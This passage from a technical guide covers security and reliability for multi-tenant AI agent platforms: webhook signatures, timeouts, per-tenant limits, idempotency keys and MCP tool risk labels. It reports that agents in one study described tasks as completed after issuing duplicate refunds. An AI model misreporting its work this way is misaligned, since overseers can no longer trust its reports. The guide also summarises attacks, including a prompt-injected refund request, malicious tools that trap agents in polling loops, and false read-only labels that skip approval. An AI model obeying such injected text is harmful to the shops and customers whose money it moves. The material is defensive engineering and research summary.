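Standard Webhooks is a specification for signing and delivering event notifications, and a platform can sign tool calls the same way. Version 1.0.0 dates from December 2023, when Willison recommended it to anyone implementing webhooks (*Standard Webhooks 1.0.0*, 2023). Hacohen writes in *Announcing Standard Webhooks* that its designers chose to write down existing good practice instead of inventing their own.

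Sent's *Webhook Security*, the documentation of a messaging service, sets out the calculation. For a refund of 60 euros on order 4417, it goes like this:

1. The platform gives the message an identifier, `msg_8841`, and reads its clock. The time in seconds since the start of 1970 is 1796472000, which is noon UTC on 5 December 2026.
2. It joins the identifier, the timestamp and the exact bytes of the body with full stops: `msg_8841.1796472000.{"order":4417,"amount":60}`.
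3. It takes the shop's secret, removes the prefix `whsec_` and decodes the rest from base64, a way of writing bytes as text. The decoded bytes are the key.
4. It computes the HMAC-SHA256 of the joined string with this key, which gives 32 bytes.
5. It writes the result in base64, puts `v1,` in front and sends it in a header called `webhook-signature`. Two more headers carry the identifier and the timestamp.

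SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into 32 bytes in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. HMAC applies it twice:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is SHA-256, m is the message and K is the key, padded with zeros to 64 bytes. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, ‖ means joining, and ipad and opad are fixed 64-byte constants. Hashing the key and message together only once would be unsafe, because anyone who saw the code for one message could compute a valid code for certain longer messages without knowing the key.

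The shop's server then checks the request:

1. It reads the raw body, up to a size limit. Svix considers 1 MB generous for most events.
2. It rejects the request if the timestamp is more than five minutes from its own clock.
3. It repeats the calculation with its copy of the secret and compares the two codes.
4. It looks up the identifier and does nothing further if it has already handled that message.
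5. Only then does it parse the body and pay.

The order matters because many web frameworks parse the body before the developer's code sees it. If the server then writes the parsed data out again, it may produce `{"amount": 60, "order": 4417}`, which is the same data in different bytes, so the codes don't match. Svix reports that teams respond to such failures by switching verification off. Zapier recommends one of the official Standard Webhooks libraries, which build the signed string and check the timestamp.

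The comparison in step 3 should take the same time no matter which bytes of the code are wrong. Ordinary comparison stops at the first byte that differs, so a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who could measure this perfectly would need at most 256 guesses for each of the 32 bytes, or 8,192 in total, instead of up to 2²⁵⁶. In practice, each guess would need many measurements, and a guessed code is valid for only one timestamp, so the attacker would have only minutes to find it. Svix says the leak is hard to demonstrate over the internet and suggests checking for it in code review. Most languages have a ready-made constant-time comparison, so there is little reason not to use it.

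### Changing the amount, the time and the tenant

Suppose an attacker finds a copy of the signed refund request in a log but doesn't have the secret.

| What the attacker does | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Changes 60 euros to 900 | Signature, because the body has changed |
| Sends the request unchanged an hour later | Time window |
| Sends it an hour later with a new timestamp | Signature, because the timestamp is part of the signed string |
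| Sends it unchanged a minute later | Identifier, because the server has already handled it |
| Sends it to another shop's server | Signature, because that shop has a different secret |

Resending a request unchanged is a replay attack. If the time window were the only protection, an attacker would have five minutes to resend the request, enough for 1,500 refunds of 60 euros unless the shop's own records show that it has already refunded order 4417. The server should check and record the request's identifier in a single step, because two copies that arrive together could otherwise both pass.

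The server has to store each identifier for as long as it would accept the timestamp. That can be up to ten minutes if the server also allows for a platform clock that runs five minutes fast. Svix's example keeps identifiers for seven days to also recognise late retries, which carry the same identifier and a fresh timestamp.

The event's identifier must be part of the signed string, or an attacker can change it. In the older of Sent's two formats, the signed string contains an identifier for the endpoint, but the event's identifier is sent in a separate, unsigned header. Someone replaying such a request within five minutes could change that header and get past the duplicate check, unless the body also contains the event's identifier and the server checks that copy instead. The newer format follows Standard Webhooks and signs the event's identifier.

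### One secret per tenant and endpoint

The Standard Webhooks string does not include the address the request is sent to. If the bicycle shop had a second tool, `cancel_order`, with the same secret, an attacker could send the signed refund request to that tool's address and the signature would match. The server might ignore the amount and cancel order 4417. A separate secret for each endpoint prevents this and also keeps a leak from one endpoint from affecting the others, as Svix's *Webhook secret* notes.

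Anthropic's *Subscribe to webhooks* describes this arrangement for notifications from its agent platform. Each endpoint belongs to one workspace and has its own 32-byte secret, which the console shows only once. Twilio's *OAuth 2.0* (2026) announces rules that let customers use different credentials or signatures for different webhook addresses.

A single secret for the whole platform would be much worse. Every tenant with an endpoint would need the secret to check signatures, and anyone who can check an HMAC signature can also create one. A rival bicycle shop on the same platform could write a refund request for 900 euros, sign it with the shared secret and send it to the first shop, whose server could not distinguish it from a real call.

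Separate secrets also help if the rival registers the first shop's address as its own tool. As with the clinics' diary server, a firewall that admits the platform's IP addresses lets the rival's call through. But the platform signs that call with the rival's secret, so the first shop's server rejects it.

### Replacing a secret without losing calls

If the platform and the shop can't switch to a new secret at the same instant, the shop will reject genuine calls until both have switched. Standard Webhooks avoids this by allowing several signatures in one header. After a secret changes, Sent signs each request with both the old and the new one for 24 hours, and the receiver accepts the request if either signature matches the secret it holds. With Sent's older format, the old secret stops working at once.

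If a thief has the old secret, the shop should switch quickly instead of using the full 24 hours. Once its server checks signatures only against the new secret, it will reject the thief's forgeries, even though the platform is still signing its own requests with the old secret as well.

The overlap is riskier if the receiver accepts two secrets. If the shop signs results and the platform checks them against both the old and the new secret during the change, anyone who stole the old secret can send forged results until the platform drops it. It is safer if the shop signs with both secrets and the platform switches to the new one as soon as the shop has it.

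### Public-key signatures

HMAC is less useful for settling disputes. If the shop shows a signed request for 900 euros and the platform denies sending it, the signature can't prove who is right, because the shop has the same key and could have signed the request itself. With public-key signatures, the platform signs with a private key that only it holds, and the shop checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't create signatures.

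Standard Webhooks has a variant that uses Ed25519, a public-key signature method. Starbridge's *Signature Verification* describes a service that signs every webhook this way. A request can also carry both kinds of signature, like the example payment notification in Nordic APIs' *Creating Industry Standard Webhooks With Standard Webhooks*.

However, the shop needs a trustworthy way to get the public key and its replacements. According to ngrok, PayPal sends the location of its certificate in a header of each webhook. A receiver that fetches a key this way must first confirm that the location belongs to PayPal, or an attacker could supply their own key.

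A platform can use one key pair for all tenants, since no tenant can forge a signature with the public key, but this brings back part of the problem with a platform-wide secret. The rival shop could have its own agent request a refund for order 4417, receive the signed call and forward it unchanged within five minutes to the first shop, where the signature would also be valid. The rival could also register the first shop's address as a tool again, and the platform would sign the call with the same private key.

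RFC 9421 (Backman et al.) can prevent the forwarding. It works with both HMAC and public keys, and the signer chooses which parts of a request to sign, such as the method, the address and particular headers. If the signature covers the address, the forwarded request fails at the first shop. But the rival can still register the first shop's address, and the platform will then sign the correct address. The signed content therefore also has to include the tenant's name, and the shop has to check it.

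An RFC 9421 signature tolerates changes that proxies commonly make, such as reordering headers. It covers the body only indirectly, through a hash that the signer puts in a signed header. The shop must therefore hash the body it received and compare the result with the header. If it checks only the signature, an attacker can change 60 euros to 900 in the body, and the signature will still be valid because the header hasn't changed. RFC 9421 warns that it is a toolkit and not sufficient for security by itself, and it requires each application to specify what a signature must cover.

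For `issue_refund`, HMAC with a separate secret is probably enough, because the shop has little to gain from forging requests to itself. Public-key signatures make more sense if a third company runs the endpoint or if the parties expect to argue over who ordered a payment.

### How many services sign their webhooks

ngrok, which sells a gateway that checks webhook signatures, studied 100 webhook providers and built support for more than 50. The study dates from 14 November 2022, according to the article list in ngrok's *Webhooks*. It found that 65% of the providers used HMAC and 16% had no authentication. Among those using HMAC, 31.9% signed a timestamp to limit replays and 8.5% could change secrets without an interruption. These percentages fit a group of 47 providers, so the second figure is probably just four companies. ngrok's summary applies roughly the same percentages to webhooks in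 general, but the share among all 100 providers was probably lower.

The providers also differed in how they built the signed string. Among those with at least one extra protection, such as a timestamp, only Calendly and Mux shared a procedure. About a tenth of the services that ngrok integrated omitted necessary details from their documentation. Standard Webhooks, which came out a year later, was partly a response to such differences. The steering committee listed in its *The Webhook Standard* includes an ngrok representative.

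Svix's *The State of Webhooks 2027* gives newer figures and follows a different set of 100 companies. Among those that offer webhooks, the share using HMAC-SHA256 rose from 42% in 2023 to 59% in 2026, but the share with replay protection stayed at 40%. In a larger sample of 257 webhook providers, 8%, including OpenAI and Anthropic, used the Standard Webhooks headers.

Svix had Claude score each company's public documentation and checked 136 of the scores by hand, agreeing with 95% of them. It counted anything the documentation didn't mention as absent, so the true figures may be higher. The two studies don't form a single trend, because their samples differ and ngrok's 65% includes HMAC with older hash functions. Both mainly concern event notifications, so they are weak evidence about how agent platforms sign tool calls.

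### Matching a late result to its call

When the shop sends a result after its bank has approved the refund, the platform can match it to the call like this:

1. The original call includes an identifier, `call_7302`. The shop's server replies that it has accepted the call, and the platform stops waiting.
2. An hour later, the server sends `{"call":"call_7302","status":"paid"}` to an address that the platform has given this shop. It signs the request with the secret for that address.
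3. The platform checks the signature with the secret for that address, which establishes that the result came from the shop.
4. The platform looks up `call_7302` and confirms that the shop's own agent made the call and that it is still waiting for a result.

A platform that skips the last step has an isolation flaw. The rival shop could sign a "paid" result for `call_7302` with its own secret and send it to its own address on the platform. The signature would be valid, and the first shop's agent would tell a customer that money was on its way. The platform should identify the tenant by the secret that matched, never by the request body.

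Tool servers can sign events in a similar way. In a preview feature from Smithery, the customer who wants the events supplies an address and a secret, and the MCP server signs each event and sends it directly to that address. MCP itself has no finished standard for such callbacks. According to Model Context Protocol, a working group is still specifying them, and clients currently learn of changes by asking repeatedly or holding a connection open.

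### A valid signature on a bad refund

If the forged note from the manager persuades the model to request 900 euros, the platform signs that request like any other, and every check on the shop's server passes. The signature protects the request only after it leaves the platform, and the attack happened before that.

A signature also doesn't show that a person approved the refund. The platform could put an approver's name in the signed body, but the shop would know only that the platform had written it there. For stronger evidence, the approver would have to sign the order and the amount with a key that the platform doesn't hold.

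The platform's signature on a request is no evidence that the server receiving it is trustworthy. The server can verify every request correctly and still report "paid" without making the payment, or copy customers' details elsewhere. If the server signs its result, that signature identifies the source but doesn't show whether the result is true. A signed result can also contain a prompt injection.

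Signatures let a receiver reject forged requests with little computation. Postel's *Signing and verification*, the documentation of a small webhook project, estimates about a microsecond for an HMAC check and tens of microseconds for Ed25519, compared with a fifth of a second for a real refund. Large request bodies take longer to check because the server has to hash all of them, and a big enough flood can still fill the shop's network connection. Signatures also don't help if the shop's server hangs, because correctly signed refund calls tie up the platform's workers just as unsigned ones would.

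Letting signed results arrive later reduces the load on the platform, because it doesn't have to keep a worker waiting while the bank decides. But the shop's server still has to accept the call promptly, and a server that hangs won't do that.

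## Timeouts and limits that contain a slow endpoint

A platform can limit how long a call to the bicycle shop's refund server may wait and how many workers one tenant may occupy. If the server hangs, those two limits largely determine whether the delay affects only the shop's customers or every tenant's customers.

Saraf's *Creating a Multi-Tenant AI Agent Platform Handling 7K+ Sessions Without Cross-Team Interference* describes a similar problem among teams at Salesforce. Their agents all ran inside one shared program, and a burst of traffic to one agent left the others short of computing power. Salesforce now isolates each team's agents and scales them separately. A platform with a few hundred small tenants can't easily keep spare machines for each, so it has to share workers and limit what each tenant can take.

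### How one endpoint fills the pool

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the average number of workers that calls occupy:

busy workers = calls arriving per second × seconds each call takes

It holds for long-run averages in any system where calls leave as fast as they arrive, whether they come evenly or in bursts.

Suppose the platform has 200 workers and normally handles 400 calls a second at 0.25 seconds each, which keeps 100 workers busy. Then one tenant's endpoint hangs while it receives 10 more calls a second. If the platform waits 45 seconds for each call, these calls need 10 × 45 = 450 workers. They use up the 100 spare workers in 10 seconds, 35 seconds before the first hanging call times out.

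After that, every tenant's calls have to queue, and the clinic's patients wait because of a server that receives 2.4% of the traffic. The average call now takes (400 × 0.25 + 10 × 45) / 410 = 1.34 seconds of a worker's time, so 200 workers finish about 149 calls a second while 410 arrive.

| Hanging tenants | Timeout | Limit per tenant | Workers needed for hanging calls | Are 100 spare workers enough? |
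|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 s | None | 450 | No |
| 1 | 5 s | None | 50 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 s | None | 150 | No |
| 3 | 5 s | 20 calls at once | 60 | Yes |

A shorter timeout is enough when one tenant's endpoint hangs, but not when three do. The per-tenant limit keeps each of the three to 20 workers, however long its calls last.

A platform can also reduce the resources each waiting call uses. With event-driven software, one thread can handle thousands of open connections, so 450 waiting calls might need only some extra memory. Little's law then applies to the next resource to run out. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* lists memory, threads, file descriptors and the services behind a server among the resources that slow requests use up.

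Some tools are deliberately written to hang. *MalTool* (2026) classifies tools that sleep, loop or retry excessively as denial-of-service attacks, and notes that the delay does harm even if the tool eventually returns a valid answer.

### Connection, idle and total timeouts

A timeout is the longest time a caller waits before it gives up on a request. Software that makes web requests often has several, which measure different things:

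- A connection timeout limits how long the platform waits for the shop's server to accept a connection.
- An idle timeout, which many libraries call a read timeout, limits the gap between one piece of the reply and the next.
- A total timeout limits the whole call, from looking up the address to receiving the last byte.

The connection timeout doesn't help if a hanging server still accepts connections. The idle timeout catches a server that goes silent, but not one that sends its reply a byte at a time. The source notes of urllib3, a Python library for web requests, describe a server that sends one byte every 15 seconds and so never triggers a 20-second timeout. At that speed, the 17 bytes of `{"status":"paid"}` take about four minutes. A size limit doesn't help either, since a reply would take about five years to reach 10 MiB.

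Despite its name, the library's "total" setting also measures only the time between reads, and the timeout doesn't cover the address lookup. The platform therefore needs to run its own timer outside the library and end the call after five seconds, regardless of what has arrived.

MCP has a similar weakness. A client may reset its timeout each time the server sends a progress message, since the message suggests that work is happening. A faulty server could therefore keep a call open forever by continuing to send them. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends a maximum timeout that progress messages can't extend.

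When a call times out, the platform closes the connection and frees its worker. The shop's server should then stop working on the request, but it may have already finished or be unable to stop. The platform has more control over the clinic's uploaded code because it can kill the program and everything the program started. But changes the program has already made to the clinic's database remain.

### Limits per tenant and per endpoint

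A per-tenant concurrency limit caps how many calls one tenant can have running at once, whereas a rate limit caps calls per second. A rate limit of 10 extra calls a second would have let through every hanging call in the example, where the damage came from how long the calls lasted. With a concurrency limit of 20, a tenant whose calls take 0.25 seconds can make 80 calls a second. If its server slows until each call takes 5 seconds, the same limit allows only 4 a second.

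These limits don't guarantee that workers will be free. If 300 tenants may each run 20 calls at once, together they could need 6,000 workers. Five tenants whose endpoints hang can occupy all 100 spare workers, and several endpoints may hang at once if they rely on the same payment company. The platform can move recently slow endpoints into a small separate pool, where they mostly delay each other.

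Calls over the limit can fail immediately or wait in a bounded queue, which holds a fixed number of calls and rejects the rest. A queue absorbs short bursts. If 20 calls run at a time and each takes 0.25 seconds, 40 waiting calls can all start within half a second. But if the server hangs and each call takes 5 seconds, the last of the 40 waits about 10 seconds to start.

AWS's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* warns that a queue meant to improve availability can greatly lengthen recovery after an outage, because the backlog delays new work until its results are no longer useful. Each waiting call should therefore have an expiry time. A call that expires in the queue has a clear outcome, because the platform never sent it and can tell the agent that no refund took place.

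A circuit breaker stops calls to an endpoint after repeated failures. For example, after 20 timeouts in a row, the platform could reject further calls to the shop's server, except for one trial call every 30 seconds to check whether the server has recovered. The hanging endpoint would then occupy one worker for 5 seconds in every 30, instead of 20 workers all the time. The trial call should be a lookup if the server offers one, because a refund that times out may still have gone through.

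ChatGPT similarly backs off after a certain number of replies with code 429 (too many requests) or 500 (server error) in a short period, according to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*.

A breaker should count failures separately for each combination of tenant and endpoint. If tenants shared a breaker for the same address, the rival bicycle shop could register the first shop's address, cause repeated errors there and cut off the first shop's refunds.

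### Runs that never finish

An agent can also waste resources on calls that all succeed quickly. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on platforms where customers pay a subscription and the provider pays for the model. A malicious tenant supplies a tool that reports whether a background process, such as synchronising a staff directory, has finished. The tenant then asks the agent to do an ordinary task and confirm that synchronisation is complete before stopping. The tool's answers are accurate, but new updates keep arriving, so the agent keeps checking.

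In one test, an agent had to create a channel and post a message. This normally took 5 tool calls, but the attack raised the number to 200, the agent's limit. The largest increase was in another benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 5 went from 29 requests to about 2,700. The agents still completed their original tasks. Five security scanners flagged none of the 22 attack tools that Yu and colleagues tested, while the most sensitive research detector flagged six.

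The size of these increases depends partly on the caps the researchers chose. On the channel task, the same model made 40 calls with a 40-turn limit and 200 with a 200-turn limit. The background updates were also simulated, and the agent was arguably following its instructions, since the user had asked it to wait for synchronisation. When Yu and colleagues changed the tool to check only the updates that existed at the first query, the agent stopped by itself after 22 calls.

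Other research found loops with different causes. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) changed only the text of harmless MCP servers, which drew agents into long chains of calls while they still completed their tasks. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, Discord and files fell into long exchanges. They also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with nothing to end them.

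A run needs an overall deadline, after which the platform stops the agent and any processes it started. Each call's timeout should be the shorter of its usual timeout and the time left in the run. The run also needs a cap on model turns. At 0.25 seconds each, 200 status checks take only 50 seconds of tool time and hardly burden the workers, but the model runs again after each check, which accounts for most of the cost.

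### When the refund may have gone through

Suppose the platform sends a request to refund 60 euros and gets no reply within five seconds. The shop's server may never have received the request. It may have issued the refund, but the reply was lost. Or it may still be processing the request and issue the refund a minute later. The timeout looks the same in all three cases.

| What happened to the first request | No retry | Retry as a new request | Retry with the same idempotency key |
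|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran and never will | No refund | One refund | One refund |
| It ran, but the reply got lost | One refund | Two refunds | One refund |
| It is still running | One refund | Two refunds | One refund |

A careful agent might look up the order first and retry only if it finds no refund. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works in 25,930 trials with nine models and simulated services. Six leading models, told to do everything exactly once, repeated an action in 0.5% of trials where the reply to a completed request got lost. When the first request was still running, they repeated it in 56% of trials, with rates from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. These percentages cover only trials in which Li caused the fault, so they don't show how often real services behave this way.

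Li also proved that checking can't solve the problem in general. To guarantee the refund even when the first request never ran, an agent must eventually send a second request. Until then, it can't tell whether the first request never ran or is still running. If the first goes through after the agent has sent the second, the customer gets two refunds.

If the service has a known maximum delay, waiting before the check works. In Li's trials with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result 99% of the time. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour gave the right result in 84% of trials, and the average trial took 50 minutes.

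### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a receiver recognise a repeated request and act on it only once. For the refund, it works like this:

1. The platform creates a key when the model first requests the refund, and stores it with the call.
2. The shop's server records the key before it pays, and stores the result afterwards.
3. After a timeout, the platform sends the same order, amount and key again.
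4. The server finds the key and returns the stored result. If the first attempt is still running, the server says so instead of starting another.

In the signing scheme described earlier, the message identifier can serve as the idempotency key, as long as the platform reuses it for retries. When the shop's server receives a duplicate request, it should return the first result rather than ignore the request. The server also needs an idempotency key for its own request to the payment company, because that request can time out too.

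When Li added keys to every action that could cause duplicates, the share of trials with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the trials with a late first request, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second, for example by adding `-retry1`.

Models can also choose the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an invalid one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models chose the valid key every time. The test covered four tasks. A platform can avoid the problem by managing keys itself.

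The platform must then decide which calls count as the same request. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software computes the key from the call's arguments and by default returns the stored result for any repeat within 24 hours. This prevents a second refund when a model repeats a call by mistake, but it also blocks the second refund when a customer is owed two separate refunds of 60 euros on order 4417. If the software instead creates a new key for every tool call, a model that repeats the call after a timeout can issue the same refund twice.

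A reasonable compromise is to give each call its own key but block an identical call while the first one's outcome is unknown. Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if an enforced key protects it or evidence shows that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later. A lookup that finds no refund doesn't meet the second condition unless the shop's server also confirms that nothing is still running.

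### Retries and what the agent should know

Even safe retries add load. If the platform retries every call to the hanging endpoint up to three times, 10 calls a second can become 40, and with a 5-second timeout they need 200 workers instead of 50. If a web library underneath also retries each attempt up to three times, one refund can cause 16 requests. Only one layer should retry, and it should have a budget, such as one retry for every ten calls.

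The delays between retries should grow and be partly random. The platform could, for example, wait a random time of up to one second before the first retry, up to two before the second and up to four before the third. The course notes *Backpressure, Load, and Cascading Failure* explain that without the randomness, calls that failed together would be retried together and could overload a server that had just recovered. The platform should also free the worker during the wait.

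Retries that the model can't see are dangerous when a request has no key. In Li's trials, a software layer that silently repeated timed-out requests cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a layer that checks the outcome before retrying and attaches a key. It significantly reduced duplicates, but the comparison favored the layer, because the researchers had told agents without it to retry without checking and to omit keys.

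After a timeout, the agent needs an accurate account of what happened. If the message says "The refund failed", the agent may try again, and a message that says "done" may be false. A better message would be "No reply after five seconds. The refund may have gone through. Do not request it again." The agent can then tell the customer that the shop is still confirming the refund.

The message should not overstate what the platform can do. One of Li's safeguards included a notice to the model that the safeguard would check before any identical retry, but the check couldn't detect requests that were still running. In trials with a late first request, GPT-6 Sol then asked a person for help less often (3% instead of 12%), and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

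The platform should also keep its own list of uncertain calls, because agents often don't report them. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, Li's agents described the task as completed. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), agents received an ambiguous reply in 310 trials and neither checked the outcome nor retried in 235 of them. An agent that does neither won't issue a second refund, but the customer may not get one.

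### Was 45 seconds too short?

GPT Actions give an outside service 45 seconds to complete a call. In *GPT Actions Issues / Wish List*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a tool author calls this "WAY too low" because their service waits for a slow language model. The work is legitimate and the author has little control over how long it takes, though one post doesn't show how common the problem is.

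A 45-second timeout is already long for the platform. Without a limit on each tenant's concurrent calls, 10 calls a second that each take 45 seconds need 450 workers, whether or not they succeed. With a limit of 20, a tenant's calls can never occupy more than 20 workers, and a longer timeout mainly reduces the tenant's own capacity. The tenant can make about 27 calls a minute if each takes 45 seconds, compared with 240 if each takes 5 seconds. A platform with this limit can therefore let tenants choose a longer timeout for particular tools, but it would still need a maximum because several tenants' calls may hang at once and customers in a chat won't wait forever.

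A timeout that is too short also makes it unclear whether a call succeeded. If the shop's server normally takes eight seconds to issue a refund, a 5-second timeout means the platform can't tell whether any given refund went through. Even if only one call in a thousand is that slow, 400 calls a second produce 24 uncertain outcomes a minute. The platform can safely use short timeouts for lookups such as `lookup_appointment`, because repeating them does no harm. Payments should get more time, especially if the receiving server doesn't support idempotency keys.

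### Accepting the job and returning the result later

No reasonable timeout covers an hour-long bank approval. The shop's server can let the platform poll for the result rather than send a signed callback when the bank has decided.

MCP has a standard way to do this. Bansal and Chang (2025), in *Tasks*, proposed it in October 2025 as "call-now, fetch-later", and it entered the November 2025 version of the protocol as an experiment. Since July 2026 it has been an official extension, which works as follows according to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*:

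1. The platform states in its request that it supports tasks.
2. The server decides whether this call needs one. If so, it saves the job and returns a task identifier, a suggested polling interval and the time for which it will keep the task.
3. The platform saves the identifier, frees its worker and asks for the status at intervals.
4. When the job is finished, the status reply contains the result.

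If the server needs an answer from a person while a task is running, the connection no longer has to stay open as it did in the 2025 version. The platform can ask to cancel a task, but the server only has to acknowledge the request and may finish the task anyway.

Tasks make the ambiguous timeout less likely because the first reply can come in a fraction of a second, but if that reply gets lost, the platform has no identifier for checking on the refund. The 2025 version let clients list their tasks. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that the new version dropped this because a server without sessions had no natural way to keep one client's tasks out of another's list. A refund that runs as a task therefore still needs an idempotency key.

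The platform's software should poll for the status. If the model checked every five seconds instead, an hour's wait would take 720 model turns, much like the loops that Yu and colleagues caused deliberately.

Polling also needs limits. If a tenant starts an hour-long job every second, 3,600 tasks will be open at once, by Little's law. Checking each task every five seconds takes 720 requests a second, and if each request lasts 0.25 seconds, that occupies 180 workers. Checking once a minute occupies only 15. Since the tenant's server suggests the polling interval, the platform should set its own minimum and limit how many tasks each tenant may have open.

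## Risk tiers and the treatment of an unlabelled tool

Timeouts and concurrency limits apply to calls that the platform has already decided to send. The platform also has to decide which calls to send at all, and a refund of 900 euros deserves more scrutiny than an appointment lookup. It can do this by giving each tool a risk tier, a class that determines what happens when the model requests the tool. Three tiers are enough for most purposes:

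| Tier | What the platform does with a call | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Sends it at once | The clinic's `lookup_appointment` |
| Ask | Holds it until a person has seen the arguments and agreed | The bicycle shop's `issue_refund` |
| Refuse | Returns an error, or never shows the model the tool | A tool that deletes all patient records |

The ask tier works only if the right person answers. In a coding application, this is usually the user, who owns the files at stake. In the bicycle shop's chat, the user is a customer with an interest in approving their own refund, so the shop's staff must decide. A tier can also depend on the tool call's arguments. For example, the shop might let refunds of up to 50 euros run and hold larger ones.

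The platform decides a tool's risk tier, often leaving the tenant some choice within limits. People confuse the tier with a tool annotation, which is a claim by the tool's author (that the tool only reads data, for example), and with a permission, which is what the tool's credential allows. All three can differ for the same tool. The Gmail connector described earlier has tools that only read, a token that also permits sending, and a default under which OpenAI asks before each call. Labelling the tools read-only would not stop the token from permitting sending, nor would removing that permission make the platform ask before a call.

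### MCP's four behaviour hints

MCP lets a server attach four optional hints about behaviour to each tool. Model Context Protocol specifies what a client should assume when a hint is missing:

| Hint | What it claims when true | Assumed if missing | Possible use, if the platform trusts the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True | Show a warning first |
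| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | True | Treat the result as untrusted text |

An unlabelled tool is therefore treated as one that writes and destroys data, is unsafe to repeat, and interacts with outside systems. If the clinic published `lookup_appointment` on an MCP server without labels, a client that followed the defaults would treat it like a tool for wiping a disk. This is inconvenient for the clinic, but without labels the client cannot distinguish the two tools.

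"Destructive" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. According to the Model Context Protocol's reference for C# developers, a tool is non-destructive if it makes only additive updates. `issue_refund` adds a payment and deletes nothing, so an honest author could label it non-destructive. A platform that ran all non-destructive tools without asking for approval would then pay refunds that nobody had reviewed. Skipping approval only for read-only tools is safer, though that rule also has exceptions.

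### Labels from servers that nobody vouches for

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, reviewed the original proposal for these hints and wondered what a client could do with a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. As a compromise, the protocol defines every annotation as a hint, requires clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

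A false "read-only" label is more harmful than a false "destructive" label, because it may let a deletion run instead of causing one unnecessary question. A platform could therefore accept "destructive" labels from any server and "read-only" labels only from servers it trusts. But a platform that follows MCP's defaults already assumes that an unlabelled tool is destructive, so a "destructive" label from an untrusted server adds almost no information, and Hosmer's advice leads to nearly the same result.

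Labels can also be wrong without dishonesty. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that developers sometimes change a tool's code and forget to update its description. They could easily forget to update a label too.

In March 2026, MCP's maintainers reported that developers had adopted the hints unevenly (*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*). Many servers had no hints, and clients varied in how strictly they applied the defaults. Most clients treated installing a server as sufficient evidence of trust. No client showed the hints in approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched on. The maintainers attributed the uneven adoption partly to a split among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes,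 while large companies want more hints than exist.

Two counts from later in 2026 found that many tools in the official MCP registry have no hints. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from the registry's remote servers. Of these, 74% had at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and put hints on all of them, apparently from a template. Of the remaining tools, 47.2% had no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers. In that sample, 72 servers had hints on every tool and 122 had none on any, so missing hints probably reflect the developer's habits more than the tool.

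Only 3.1% of the tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census were labelled destructive. A platform that required approval only for tools with that label would miss any dangerous tool whose author had not labelled it.

### What products do by default

Current products from OpenAI and Anthropic treat new tools quite differently:

| Product and kind of tool | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses API, remote MCP tools | Asks the developer's application before each call | The developer, for some tools or a whole server |
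| ChatGPT developer mode, MCP tools | Asks the user unless the tool has a read-only label | The user, for one tool in one conversation |
| GPT Actions, GET requests | Offers the user an "always allow" button | The GPT's builder, in the schema |
| GPT Actions, other requests | Asks the user every time | The GPT's builder, in the schema |
| Claude Managed Agents, MCP tools | Asks the customer's application | The developer, per tool or server |
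| Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's own tools | Runs | The developer, per tool or for the whole set |
| Claude Managed Agents, custom tools | No policy | The customer must write one |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* comes closest to MCP's defaults, since it treats any tool without `readOnlyHint` as a write action. But it also accepts the label when there is one, so a malicious server could label a deletion tool read-only and avoid the confirmation prompt. OpenAI calls the mode "powerful but dangerous" and intends it for developers, who have presumably chosen the server themselves. The Responses API doesn't depend on labels.

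By default, Anthropic requires approval for MCP tools so that a tool newly added to a server can't run unapproved. Its own tools run without approval by default, including `bash`, which executes any command the model writes. Letting them do so makes sense only if the sandbox and the credentials limit what a command can do. Anthropic also offers a policy called `auto`, off by default, under which its server evaluates each call.

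If a company builds its platform on Claude Managed Agents and offers `issue_refund` as a custom tool, Anthropic's service doesn't record a permission check, so the company has to supply both the approval step and the record. This case, in the last row of the table, is the easiest to overlook because a developer who has read that MCP tools require approval by default might reasonably but wrongly expect the same of custom tools.

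Sample code weakens some of these defaults. In OpenAI's guide to MCP, the main example sets `require_approval` to `"never"`. The guide explains that this example only searches public documentation, and it recommends approval for sensitive data. But a later example that reads a user's Google Calendar has the same setting. Developers often start by copying an example and changing the address, and those who copy these examples turn approval off without deciding to.

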